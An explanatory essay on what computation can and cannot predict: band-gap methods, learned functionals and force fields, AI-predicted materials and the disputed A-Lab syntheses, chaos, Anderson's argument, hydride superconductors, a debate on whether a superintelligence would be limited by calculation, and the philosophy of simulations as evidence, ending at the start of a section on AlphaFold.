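DFT is particularly weak at predicting band gaps. A band gap is a range of energies that no electron in a material can have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, and it separates insulators and semiconductors from metals. The simplest functional gives silicon a gap of about half the measured 1.1 electronvolts (eV).

Part of the trouble is that DFT was not designed to calculate this gap. The true gap is the energy needed to remove an electron from one part of a crystal and add it to another, while the energy levels in a DFT calculation belong to the imaginary electrons. Even the exact functional would generally leave too small a gap between these levels, because adding an electron shifts all of them by an amount missing from the original calculation. The common approximations increase the error by also letting each electron repel itself to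 some extent.

A family of methods called GW directly calculates what happens when an electron enters or leaves, including how the other electrons rearrange themselves around it. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared four GW methods and two of the best functionals with measured gaps. For the 94 materials on which every method could be compared, the functionals were off by an average of 0.58 and 0.82 eV. Among the GW methods, the one needing the least computation was off by 0.46 eV and the most elaborate by 0.30 eV.

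The improvement was not steady. One GW method removes the dependence on an initial DFT calculation, but it overestimates gaps by about 15%, which gave an average error of 0.60 eV. Adding a correction for the attraction between an electron and the vacancy it leaves behind removed the overestimate. An approximation can therefore be accurate because its errors cancel, and correcting only one of them can make it less accurate. With both corrections, the calculated gaps were accurate enough for Großmann and colleagues to identify several measurements as doubtful.

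The whole comparison took several million hours of processor time. The researchers tried the most elaborate method only on materials with at most six atoms in the crystal's repeating unit, and it produced a result for 101 of the 171.

### What accuracy costs

The processing time for a calculation grows with the number of atoms or electrons, N. For ordinary DFT it grows as N^3, so doubling the system multiplies the work by 2^3, or 8. Conventional GW methods scale as N^4. The method that chemists usually treat as the standard for small molecules, called coupled cluster, scales as N^7 in its most popular form, and doubling the system multiplies the work by 128. If a calculation of each kind took one minute for some small system, larger systems would take this long:

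| Size of system | N^3 | N^4 | N^7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times larger | 8 minutes | 16 minutes | 2 hours |
| 10 times larger | 17 hours | 7 days | 19 years |
| 100 times larger | 2 years | 190 years | 190 million years |

Faster computers most help the methods whose computing time grows slowest with system size. A computer a thousand times faster can handle a system ten times larger if the time grows as N^3, but only 2.7 times larger if it grows as N^7. If the work doubles with every added particle, as in the exact calculation, the faster computer can handle only ten more particles. Programmers can reduce the computing time by neglecting the weak influence of distant electrons on one another. Even so, the accurate methods still require too much computation for routine simulations of large systems.

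### Learned functionals and force fields

In recent years researchers have tried to match the accuracy of slow methods at the speed of faster ones by training a neural network on the slow methods' results. Luise and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained a functional called Skala this way. They trained the version released in 2026 on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all calculated with methods too slow for large molecules. The network supplies only the unknown exchange-correlation term, and the program calculates the rest of the energy from known physics.

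On a standard collection of 55 test sets covering compounds of the main-group elements (roughly, those other than the transition metals), Skala had a weighted average error of 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for the best hybrid functional tested. Skala was the most accurate of the eight functionals on 32 of the 55 sets, and the hybrids took three to six times as long to evaluate. Any exact functional must reflect the fact that electrons move faster when they avoid one another. This rule was not built into the network, but versions trained on the full set of data obeyed it, while most of those trained on a narrow set did not.

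Skala is less accurate on cases unlike its training data. In another test, it predicted the energy needed to break 200 small molecules into atoms. Its average error was 0.92 kcal/mol for 183 of them and 1.23 for all 200, so the other 17 must have had an average error of about 4.6. In those 17, several arrangements of the electrons matter at once, and Skala's training data included no such cases. Skala also did much worse than an old hybrid functional at ranking different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms, with an error of 8.2 kcal/mol against 2.4.

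Better data will be hardest to collect for materials in which electrons interact strongly, such as the copper oxides, because the methods that supply the training data also work poorly for them. Other researchers are applying Skala to new kinds of problems. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) extends it from molecules to condensed matter, and *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) tests it on excited molecules, although it was trained mainly on molecules in their lowest-energy state.

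A learned force field predicts the energy and the force on each atom from the positions of the atoms, without modelling the electrons. It is trained on a large number of DFT calculations. Since each atom responds mainly to its neighbours, the computation can grow roughly in proportion to N, and a simulation can follow far more atoms for far longer. But a force field trained on DFT results also reproduces the errors of DFT. Luise and colleagues therefore propose training a functional on computationally demanding calculations of small molecules, then using that functional to produce better training data for force fields.

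### Chaos

For some predictions even an infinitely fast computer would not be enough. The weather is chaotic, which means that it magnifies tiny differences at the start, as the double pendulum does. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, so that an initial error δ becomes δ × 2^t after t days. Each thousandfold improvement in the accuracy of measurements would then keep forecasts useful for only about ten more days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 2^10, or 1,024.

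The real atmosphere may be harder to predict. Edward Lorenz, a pioneer of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large storms. If so, each further improvement would extend forecasts by less than the last, and detailed forecasts would be impossible beyond a few weeks. AI weather models have improved forecasts, but they too must start from imperfect measurements.

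The motion of molecules is far more chaotic than the weather. In ordinary air, a molecule collides with others about seven billion times a second, and each collision magnifies an error in its direction a few hundred times. An error of one part in 10^30 would ruin a prediction of the molecule's path in about two billionths of a second. Yet the pressure of the air is easy to predict, because it is an average over an enormous number of molecules. Most properties that people want from a material, such as its density, melting point or band gap, are also averages or belong to a stable state. Chaos therefore does little to explain why materials are hard to calculate. It matters more for single events, such as where the first crack will start in a piece of glass.

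### "More is Different"

The physicist Philip Anderson gave another reason in his 1972 article *More is Different*. He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Large collections of particles behave in new ways, and understanding them requires new concepts, which he thought were as fundamental as those of particle physics.

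One of his examples was the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen atom passes through the base and back tens of billions of times a second, so in its lowest-energy state the molecule points equally in both directions, as the symmetry of the laws suggests. A sugar molecule could in principle turn into its mirror image in the same way, but it is so much larger that it practically never does. Sugar from living things all has the same handedness, even though the electrical forces between its atoms favour neither hand. A theorist who looked only for the lowest-energy state would wrongly predict an equal mixture of both, unless they knew that large systems can settle into a state less symmetrical than their laws.

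The history of superconductivity supports Anderson's view that concepts are necessary. Experimenters discovered superconductivity in 1911, and physicists had the necessary quantum mechanics by the late 1920s, but they did not realise until 1957 that electrons in superconductors form pairs. Before then, nobody had deduced the effect from the equations. Even with the idea of pairs, physicists did not foresee superconductivity in copper oxides.

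Anderson's argument is weaker if it means that collective behaviour cannot be calculated. Simulated water molecules can freeze into ice even though the program specifies only the forces between molecules. The best evidence that some collective properties cannot be calculated is a theorem that Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible infinite grid of quantum particles, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. But their proof uses grids designed so that the particles encode the steps of a computer program, and any real sample is finite.

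Large systems can also be easier to predict than small ones. An engineer can use two measured constants to calculate how far a steel beam will bend, without considering its electrons. Anderson was right that such shortcuts rarely come from the basic laws alone. But once people have the right concept, they can often use it to calculate new cases, as with the hydrides.

### Superconductors made of hydrogen

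In the simplest form of the 1957 theory, a material becomes superconducting below the temperature

T_c = 1.13 × Θ × exp(−1/λ)

where Θ is the typical frequency of the crystal's vibrations, expressed as a temperature, and λ measures how strongly those vibrations bind electrons into pairs. Light atoms vibrate fastest, so the physicist Neil Ashcroft suggested looking at hydrogen under high pressure, and in 2004 at compounds rich in hydrogen.

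In 2014 a group at Jilin University in China used DFT and a more detailed version of this theory to study H3S, a compound with three hydrogen atoms for each sulphur atom. They predicted that at two million atmospheres it would superconduct below a temperature between 191 and 204 kelvin. Mikhail Eremets and colleagues in Mainz were meanwhile compressing ordinary hydrogen sulphide, H2S, for which another group had predicted about 80 kelvin. In 2015 they reported superconductivity at 203 kelvin and about 1.5 million atmospheres, a record at the time. The H2S had broken down under pressure and formed H3S. Theorists then predicted about 280 kelvin for a lanthanum hydride, and experimenters measured 250 to 260 kelvin.

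These compounds suited the theory well. Vibrations bind the electrons in the way the 1957 theory describes, the electrons do not repel one another strongly enough to make DFT unreliable, and the crystals have small repeating units, so a computer can search many possible arrangements. The calculations were still an imperfect guide, since the Mainz group had set out to test a different compound and a much lower temperature.

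### Making the predicted crystals

Researchers have since predicted hundreds of thousands of new materials. Most of these predictions concern stability, which depends on the energies of competing materials. Suppose a compound XY has an energy of −1.0 eV per atom, while X2Y and XY2 average −1.1. A sample of XY can lower its energy by separating into equal parts of the other two, so the calculation counts XY as unstable. A compound is predicted to be stable only if no mixture of other materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The prediction can therefore be wrong if nobody thought to include a competing compound.

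Google DeepMind's GNoME is a learned model that estimates these energies far faster than DFT can. Its developers generated candidate crystals, largely by swapping elements in known ones, and used the model to select the promising candidates. They then checked those with DFT and added the results to the training data. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, reports that this produced 2.2 million new structures, 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth pursuing. About 48,000 stable materials had been available for training. Kohli, who set up DeepMind's science programme, puts the gain at eight hundred years of progress. But he also says that the promising candidates still have to be made and tested, which undercuts his estimate because he is counting predictions as if they were materials. According to *From prediction to realization*, AI had identified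 millions of stable structures by the time the paper was published, while laboratories had made only several hundred.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, seemed to show that the gap could close quickly. Its robots mix powders, heat them and record how the product scatters X-rays. Software then identifies the crystals present and adjusts the recipe if the target is missing. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

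Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The most common problem was disorder. The calculations that predicted the targets assign every atom in a small repeating unit a definite place, but in many real crystals two elements share the same sites at random. For 24 of the 36 products that the A-Lab counted as full successes, the predicted crystal was an ordered version of a known disordered one, and the X-ray data showed no sign of that ordering.

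For the target Mg3NiO4, an ordered arrangement of the metal atoms would have produced an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The peak was missing, and the spacing of the atoms matched a mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for years. Five other products were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues also judged that 18 of the 36 fits to the X-ray data were too poor to rely on, and that three compounds had already been reported in the form the A-Lab claimed.

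In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, re-analysed the other 40 by hand, and confirmed 36 of them. Reviewers checked this analysis. In the corrected paper's title, "inorganic" replaces "novel". The correction settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour. Its defence of the software's ability to recognise what it has made relies on a looser standard, which counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

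In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard to 34 three-element compounds from three public databases. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. Eight targets formed the predicted crystal or another ordered crystal of the same composition. Of these eight, three were already known and three others were entirely new compounds. In ten cases, the elements shared sites that the prediction had kept separate. Eleven samples separated into several substances, one formed a different kind of disordered mixture, and four could not be identified.

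Temperature explains why disorder is so common. The databases compare energies at absolute zero, but a hot material minimises E − TS, where E is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy, which is larger when there are more ways to arrange the atoms. If two elements share sites equally and at random, TS is 76 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom on those sites at 1,000 °C. In Hf2MoIr, where molybdenum and iridium make up half the atoms, that is 38 meV per atom overall. One database put the ordered crystal only 12 meV per atom below its competitors. The material still lacked the predicted order after a week at 1,000 °C.

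The databases also differ on which compounds are stable. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another. For two targets, the values differed by about 100 meV per atom, several times the predicted stability margin of most of the successful compounds.

Results have varied widely from one group of predictions to another. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe several earlier tests alongside their own.

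| Predicted compounds | Attempted | New and ordered as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One family with 18 outer electrons per formula unit | 16 | 15 |
| Sulphides and selenides | 15 | 0 |
| Database targets in a study by Prein and colleagues | 16 | at most 1 |
| Database targets melted by Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 3 |

In the family with 15 successes out of 16, chemists already had a good idea of which compounds should be stable, and the best products were at least 130 meV per atom lower in energy than their calculated competitors. That is about five times the typical margin among the eight targets that formed in the 2026 test. Calculation worked best when interpolating within familiar chemistry, where the energy differences were larger than the likely errors.

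Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three checks would have improved their choice of targets: a learned model had to give a low probability of disorder, one of the databases had to list the compound as stable, and a learned force field had to predict that vibrations would not change the crystal's structure. Eleven targets passed all three, including all eight that formed. But the researchers chose this combination of checks using the same 34 results, so it still has to be validated on new ones. A compound that fails to form in an arc furnace might still form by another route.

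### Would a superintelligence do better?

In *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal uses band gaps to argue that calculation would limit even a machine far more intelligent than any human. Such a machine could learn all the relevant laws from an encyclopedia, titotal argues, but its computing time would still be limited. According to titotal, no practical method can calculate every crystal's band gap to within 1%. In results the essay cites, an advanced GW method missed the gap of calcium oxide by 7%, of diamond by 8% and of zinc oxide by 11%. Running the method for longer would not help, because the errors come from the approximation it uses.

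A superintelligence might find a better approximation, but titotal argues that mathematics limits the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, and that there is no reason to assume this limit is far above what physicists have already achieved. Some properties are also harder to calculate than the band gap, and a real block of silicon contains impurities that no one can deduce from the laws of physics. The superintelligence would therefore need to run experiments, which take time.

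One reader objected that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had already overcome a problem that looked just as hopeless, by learning from known structures instead of solving the equations. titotal replied that success on one problem is weak evidence of how difficult another is, and other commenters added that natural proteins may be unusually easy cases, because evolution favours chains that fold reliably. Skala is a closer comparison, since it improves the approximation itself, and the essay had allowed that this might happen. But so far it has improved calculations of the energies of molecules. For band gaps, the most elaborate method in the 2025 comparison still had an average error of more than 20%, partly because even a small error is a large fraction of a small gap.

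Mathematics gives titotal's view some support. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed that a fast way to compute the exact functional for every system would also solve a class of problems that most experts think too hard even for quantum computers. (A quantum computer could at least store the state of 300 two-state particles, using 300 two-state components.) *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that results about computational complexity set no practical bound on what an AI can do, because they mostly concern methods that must work for every case as the cases grow without limit. A chemist needs answers only for particular materials, and these may have regularities that a clever method can exploit.

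Another reader compared this to chess, where a strong player does not need to play perfectly to win. Much of materials science does not need perfect calculations either. By titotal's own account, physicists routinely use rough calculations to discard most of a long list of candidate materials, then make the few that remain. A machine with better approximations would have fewer to make, even if it never reached 1% accuracy. How many fewer depends on whether good approximations exist for the difficult materials. For the copper oxides, no theorem rules one out, but in forty years researchers have not found one that reliably predicts their transition temperatures.

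## Can a simulation count as evidence in the way an experiment does?

When a calculation is accurate enough, people can use it in place of an experiment. Aircraft makers simulate the air flowing over many wing designs and build only a few. For more than three decades after 1992, the United States judged the condition of its nuclear weapons without exploding one. Philosophers disagree about whether such simulations provide the same kind of evidence as experiments, and whether that evidence can be as strong. The question is difficult partly because most experiments also use a stand-in for what the researcher wants to understand. A researcher who gives a new drug to mice usually wants to learn about patients, much as an engineer who simulates a wing wants to learn about a real aircraft.

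### Does the stand-in have to share the target's material?

Philosophers distinguish the object a researcher works on from the target the researcher wants to learn about. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that experiments support stronger conclusions than models do because "the world and experiment share the same stuff". In her examples from economics, people who trade in a laboratory market are real people making real decisions, however artificial the rules, while a mathematical model of a market contains only equations. Francesco Guala had similarly argued in 2002 that an experiment's object resembles its target in its material causes, while a simulation's object resembles its target only in form. Emily Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, calls their shared view the materiality thesis.

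The thesis is attractive because a mouse has a liver, an immune system and gut bacteria whether or not the researcher has thought about them, and any of these may change what a drug does, whereas a simulated patient contains only the processes that somebody knew about and wrote into the program.

But a mouse and a patient are made of the same material only up to a point. As Parke observes, nearly all living things consist of the same few chemical elements, so a researcher can infer very little from that similarity. Mice and people are both mammals but belong to different genera. A mouse may break down a drug with a different enzyme than a person does, and drugs that work in animals often fail in patients.

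The philosopher Wendy Parker replied to Guala and Morgan in 2009 that the object has to resemble the target in the respects that matter for the question, and that sharing its material is only one way to do so. Wind tunnels support this. How air flows around a wing depends largely on the Reynolds number,

Re = vL/ν

where v is the speed of the air, L the distance from the front of the wing to the back, and ν the air's viscosity divided by its density. For a wing 4 metres from front to back, landing at 70 metres per second, the Reynolds number is about 19 million. For a model one-twentieth the size, in the same air at the same speed, it is under 1 million, and the air may break away from the model's upper surface at a different angle. The model sits in exactly the right material and can still give the wrong answer. Blowing the air twenty times faster would restore the Reynolds number, but the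 flow would then be supersonic. Some wind tunnels use cold, compressed nitrogen instead, which is denser and less viscous than ordinary air, so engineers get a better match by changing the material.

Whether shared material matters can also depend on what the researcher wants to infer. Parke illustrates this with Richard Lenski's experiment on twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one cell. In three of the twelve, the mutation rate had risen about a hundredfold after 10,000 generations. Lenski's colleagues inferred that the same could happen in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. This inference relies on these bacteria being closely related to the ones in the experiment.

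The group also noticed that evolution could proceed in jumps. In one population, the average cell size stayed steady for 300 generations, grew by more than 25% in the next 100, then stayed steady for another 300. The researchers suggested that rare beneficial mutations might explain some abrupt changes in the fossil record in the same way. Their argument depends on beneficial mutations being rare and the environment being constant, and hardly at all on the organism being a bacterium. A computer simulation could have both features.

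### What justifies the step from stand-in to target?

A wing simulation does not follow directly from the laws of fluid flow, because engineers replace the smaller eddies with approximate formulas that contain fitted numbers. They do this because representing every eddy would take far too many grid points for any computer. By a standard rough estimate, the number of points grows as Re^(9/4), where Re is the Reynolds number, and comes to about 2 × 10^16 for the landing wing.

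Winsberg's *Simulated Experiments* (2003) describes similar compromises in simulations of a shock wave striking a bubble of gas. The programs start from well-established equations for a gas without friction. But a shock front is too thin for any practical grid to capture, so programmers add assumptions that contradict the theory. Treating the gas as highly viscous, for example, spreads the front over several grid points. Programmers learned which false assumptions are acceptable through years of trial and error, partly by comparing their results with laboratory experiments.

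In later work, Winsberg argued that simulations and experiments differ mainly in the background knowledge that justifies drawing conclusions about the target from the object studied. For simulations, this is knowledge of how to build such models. An engineer trusts a simulated wing because the equations have passed many tests and the approximations have worked on similar wings. A medical researcher trusts results from a mouse because mice and people share ancestry and some earlier drugs acted alike in both. On this account, neither method is better in general, since either kind of knowledge may be good or poor.

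This view fits both cases better than the materiality thesis does. At cruising speed, air follows the surface of a wing closely and the usual approximations are accurate, so a simulation of a conventional wing deserves more confidence than a mouse study of an unfamiliar drug. Near a stall, the air breaks away in large, unsteady eddies and the approximations are much less reliable, so engineers go back to wind tunnels and test flights, even though the same laws of fluid flow apply.

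Parke reaches a similar conclusion. She thinks experiments tend to have the advantage over simulations when researchers know little about the target, as with a new combination of drugs. When they know a lot, the advantage can disappear. Chemists can calculate how the angles between bonds in DNA would change if arsenic replaced phosphorus, and in her view they would learn nothing more by making the molecule, which would be far more expensive. She grants that this knowledge came from observation and experiment, but denies that the next experiment must therefore be worth more than the next simulation.

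### Can a simulation confound the people who run it?

Morgan's second argument does not depend on how closely the object resembles the target. She holds that a model can surprise its maker, but only an experiment can also confound, by producing a result that existing theory cannot explain. One of her examples is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Simple economic theory predicts that both will betray, but many people cooperate in the laboratory. Experimenters first suspected a flaw in their methods and varied the design to get rid of the effect. It persisted, and economists came to accept that it needed explaining. A model that assumed purely selfish players could not have revealed this, because an economist could have traced any output, however strange, back to the assumptions.

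Parke answers this question with the example of Avida, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. Its researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they tested a copy of each new mutant in a separate environment and removed the mutant from the main population if the mutation was beneficial. The population kept adapting anyway, because some of the code had evolved to perform worse when it received the test environment's particular inputs, and so was not removed.

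Nobody had foreseen this result, so simulations can surprise the people who run them. But the researchers could explain it from the program's rules, and it revealed an oversight in their test rather than an unknown fact about living things. By contrast, while investigating the mottled colours of maize, Barbara McClintock discovered that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another, which biologists had thought impossible. Parke concedes that studies of material systems are probably much better at uncovering hidden molecular mechanisms.

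The simulated wing has the same limitation as Avida. If the program treats the wing as rigid, it will never show flutter, a vibration in which a flexible wing bends and twists until it may break, however accurately the computer solves the equations for the air. A real wing can flutter whether or not its designer has heard of the effect. Engineers can include flutter in a simulation, but someone had to discover it first. An experiment on mice can also confound researchers, but only with facts about mice. If a drug harms people through a molecule that mice lack, testing it on a thousand mice will not reveal the harm.

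### Is running a simulation a kind of experiment?

Some philosophers have defended simulations by arguing that they are experiments. Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, rejects this because an experimenter has to observe the same system that they intervene on. In a simulation, that system would have to be either the computer or the target.

Wendy Parker had argued that a simulation is an experiment on the computer that runs it. Beisbart replies that an engineer who reads a lift force off the screen learns nothing about the state of the processor, and on a shared network may not know which machine ran the simulation. The real wing is no better a candidate for the object of the experiment, because nobody touches or observes it during the simulation.

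Beisbart adds that a simulation's assumptions and starting values already imply its result. The engineer may need a computer to work out that result, but real air has no effect on it. In a wind tunnel, the engineer's beliefs about the equations don't affect the airflow, and an engineer who did not know the equations could run the same test. Beisbart's historical example is the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Their apparatus could have detected such motion but did not. Anyone simulating the experiment would first have had to assume either that the Earth moves through an ether or that it does not, and that assumption would have determined the result.

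A simulation cannot refute its own assumptions without outside data, while an experiment on a mouse can refute a hypothesis about mice. Neither result automatically carries over to the system researchers want to learn about. Beisbart treats the inference from mouse to patient as a separate step from the experiment.

Margaret Morrison has objected that in some sciences the line between simulation and experiment is hard to draw. Once a detector has recorded its data, much of the experimental work in particle physics consists of adjusting numbers in a model and comparing the results. The search for supersymmetric particles worked this way, but its results could have contradicted the standard model only because the collider produced real collisions.

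Simulations can still have value as evidence even if they are not experiments. Beisbart imagines a mathematical genius who can carry out a simulation's steps in her head within milliseconds and makes the same kinds of error as a computer. Scientists could use her answers exactly as they use the computer's, yet nobody would call her calculation an experiment. Whatever authority a simulation has must therefore come from something other than being an experiment.

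Wendy Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, suggests that a simulation's value as evidence comes from evidence already collected. She compares a simulation to a pathologist who tells a patient that a tumour is benign. The patient has not seen the tissue and could not interpret it, but a reliable pathologist's report is good evidence that supporting medical evidence exists. A weather forecast similarly stands in for yesterday's measurements and the established laws that connect them with tomorrow's temperature. She calls this higher-order evidence. The results of a randomised trial can be first-order evidence, because they bear directly on whether a drug works.

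On this view, a simulation can give people new knowledge even though it adds nothing to what its assumptions and data already imply. A person who reads a reliable forecast learns something they could not have worked out from what they already knew. An engineer who simulates a wing may also learn its lift, which nobody can work out just by looking at the equations. But counting a simulation and the data behind it as two independent pieces of evidence would be a mistake, like a patient trusting a pathologist's report more after hearing it twice.

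### Verification and validation

Engineers use the word verification for checking that a simulation solves its equations correctly, and validation for checking that they are the right equations. Suppose an engineer calculates a wing's lift coefficient, a standard measure of lift, on three grids, halving the spacing each time:

| Grid spacing | Calculated lift coefficient |
|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.5200 |
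| Half as wide | 0.5050 |
| A quarter as wide | 0.5013 |

The first grid refinement changes the answer by 0.0150 and the second by about a quarter of that. If the changes keep shrinking by a factor of four, the answer will settle at 0.500. This pattern is good evidence that the program is approaching the true solution of its equations. If a wind tunnel test then gives 0.450, the simulation has passed verification but failed validation, and refining the grid further will not remove the discrepancy.

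Verification also includes checking that the code does what its programmers intended, but this check can rarely be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by John Symons and Jack Horner that typical scientific software has more than 100 million paths through its instructions, too many to test them all. Scientists also can't assume that software errors occur at random, as they often can with measurement errors, so they may learn little about the other paths by testing a sample.

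Simulations are often hard to validate because people run them to make up for scarce measurements of the target. They then test parts of the system separately, for example by comparing the simulated flow over a flap with measurements of a real flap. These tests don't show whether the parts interact as the model assumes. According to *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2*, engineers who use simulations to certify a structure need experiments to narrow down uncertain parameters and to estimate the errors caused by wrong or missing physics.

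Winsberg has pointed out that the two kinds of checking cannot always be separated. If the coarse grid's error in the example had been −0.05, it would have cancelled the error in the equations, and the coarse simulation would have matched the wind tunnel exactly. Modellers sometimes choose equations with such effects in mind. In the 1950s, Norman Phillips's simulation of the circulation of the atmosphere produced realistic winds for a few weeks of simulated time before its numerical errors grew out of control. Akio Arakawa later solved the problem by rewriting the step-by-step formulas so that the errors could not build up in this way. The success of such a program depends on the equations and the method of calculation together, so a good match with observations does not show that either is right on its own.

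Calibration further complicates the comparison with experiments. Haar, in *Simulation and Calibration* (2021), argues that calibration changes what a simulation can show, and that philosophers who compare simulations with experiments have to take this into account. Engineers at oil companies, for example, cannot measure how easily oil flows through every part of the rock thousands of metres down, so they adjust these values until the simulation reproduces what the wells have produced so far. The program, which described an imagined reservoir before calibration, now contains information about a particular one. In Beisbart's terms, nature has answered some questions after all, but before the simulation began.

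Calibration can also create false confidence. JPT's *Bayesian-Style History Matching* warns that engineers who fit a realistic but inaccurate reservoir model to a large amount of field data risk underestimating the uncertainty of their forecasts. If the measurement errors are independent, 10,000 measurements shrink the statistical uncertainty in a fitted value to a hundredth of what one measurement would leave. But they don't correct a model that omits a crack in the rock, so the forecast stays wrong even as the calculated uncertainty becomes very small.

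### The US nuclear stockpile since 1992

The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, the last of them in September 1992. It kept its weapons, but their materials age and their parts need replacing. In the mid-1990s the government began to spend heavily on supercomputers and on programs that simulate how a weapon would behave. Every year the directors of the weapons laboratories report on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, and for decades they reported that the country did not need to resume testing to be sure.

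This is probably the most consequential case of simulation replacing an experiment, but simulation replaced only the full test. The laboratories still take weapons apart to inspect them, study how materials age, test components, and run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They use the results to improve the simulations and to decide which changes in an old weapon need attention.

The simulations also depend on the tests before 1992. Scientists calibrated parts of the programs to records of those tests, and they check whether new versions reproduce the old results. Agreement with a test used for calibration does not validate a program, so it matters which records the scientists hold back. The method is most trustworthy for a weapon that has changed little since its design was tested, because the prediction is then close to an interpolation. As small changes accumulate, the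 prediction becomes more of an extrapolation. This is a strong reason to keep refurbished weapons close to the tested designs. A country with the same computers but no test records would have far less reason to trust its simulations.

Simulations can be wrong outside the range of earlier data, as they were at the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California that belongs to the same programme. The facility heats and compresses small capsules of hydrogen until the nuclei fuse. Simulations had suggested that it could achieve ignition, in which fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers, by 2012. The first campaign fell far short. The facility succeeded only in December 2022, when a shot released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, after scientists had spent ten years using failed shots to correct their designs and models. Compressing a capsule with a laser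 is a different problem from assessing an existing weapon, so the early failure does not show that the stockpile assessments are wrong. But the simulation programs came from laboratories with extensive experience of simulating fusion, and that experience was not enough to make the predictions accurate.

The assessments are higher-order evidence in Wendy Parker's sense, because the directors' confidence stands in for old test records, newer laboratory results and well-tested physics. That underlying evidence can justify a great deal of confidence. But there has been no full test for three decades, so nobody has been able to compare a prediction of how a whole weapon would perform with the result, and those years don't count as a record of successful predictions.

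### Simulations as instruments

Some philosophers now argue that the debate has been misdirected by asking whether a simulation is more like a theory or an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2023 proposal by Ramón Alvarado to class simulations as scientific instruments, alongside microscopes and thermometers. A model can exist as equations on paper, but a simulation has to run on a physical machine. A simulation that fails is also still a simulation, just as a broken thermometer is still a thermometer. Instrument makers spend years refining and calibrating their devices before anyone relies on them, and Alvarado thinks simulations should go through the same process before people trust them. He and Symons reject the idea that trusting the mathematics and the experts behind a simulation is enough to justify trusting the simulation, just as the soundness of arithmetic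 doesn't show that a particular person is good at it.

The comparison between simulations and measuring instruments works less well in one respect, because a simulation doesn't automatically respond to changes in the object it represents. A thermometer's reading changes with the patient's temperature, but a wing simulation would give the same output if the real wing had a crack in it. Weather simulations are closer to ordinary instruments because forecasters feed them new measurements several times a day.

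Juan Durán prefers to call simulation a scientific method distinct from both theory and experiment. No one can follow every step of a large simulation, but Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may still trust the results if the process reliably gives correct ones. They argue that scientists can judge this reliability from outside, for instance from the methods used to check the simulation and the competence of the people who built it. Alvarado objects that users of an instrument also need to know how it goes wrong, which requires some knowledge of what happens inside.

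How well people need to understand a simulation's inner workings seems to depend on how often they can check its results. A weather office finds out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, so it can measure how reliable its forecasts are without tracing every calculation. The weapons laboratories cannot check their results this way for a complete weapon, so they have to work out in advance where their programs might fail and look for an experiment that would expose the error.

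## How well do models trained on data predict proteins, cells and weather?

Some of the most accurate weather programs are now trained on records of past weather and contain no equations of air flow. Other trained models predict the shapes of most proteins nearly as accurately as laboratories measure them. But models trained on data from millions of cells have often done no better than a simple average at predicting how switching off a gene affects a cell.

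### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long, made from 20 kinds. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, largely determines the shape the chain folds into, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a sequence quickly from DNA, but working out a single shape in the laboratory takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of proteins with known shapes at about 100,000, compared with billions of known sequences.

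Nobody can find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions relative to the one before it, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. Simulating the forces between the atoms is also impractical for most proteins, because the computation takes too long and the formulas for those forces are not accurate enough.

DeepMind's AlphaFold relies on evolution instead. It first collects the sequences of related proteins, many from other species, and lines them up. If positions 12 and 57 on the chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation that puts a larger amino acid at position 12 may stop the protein from folding, unless another mutation puts a smaller one at position 57. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together. Pairs that change together are a clue to which parts of the chain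 lie side by side, even if they are far apart along it.

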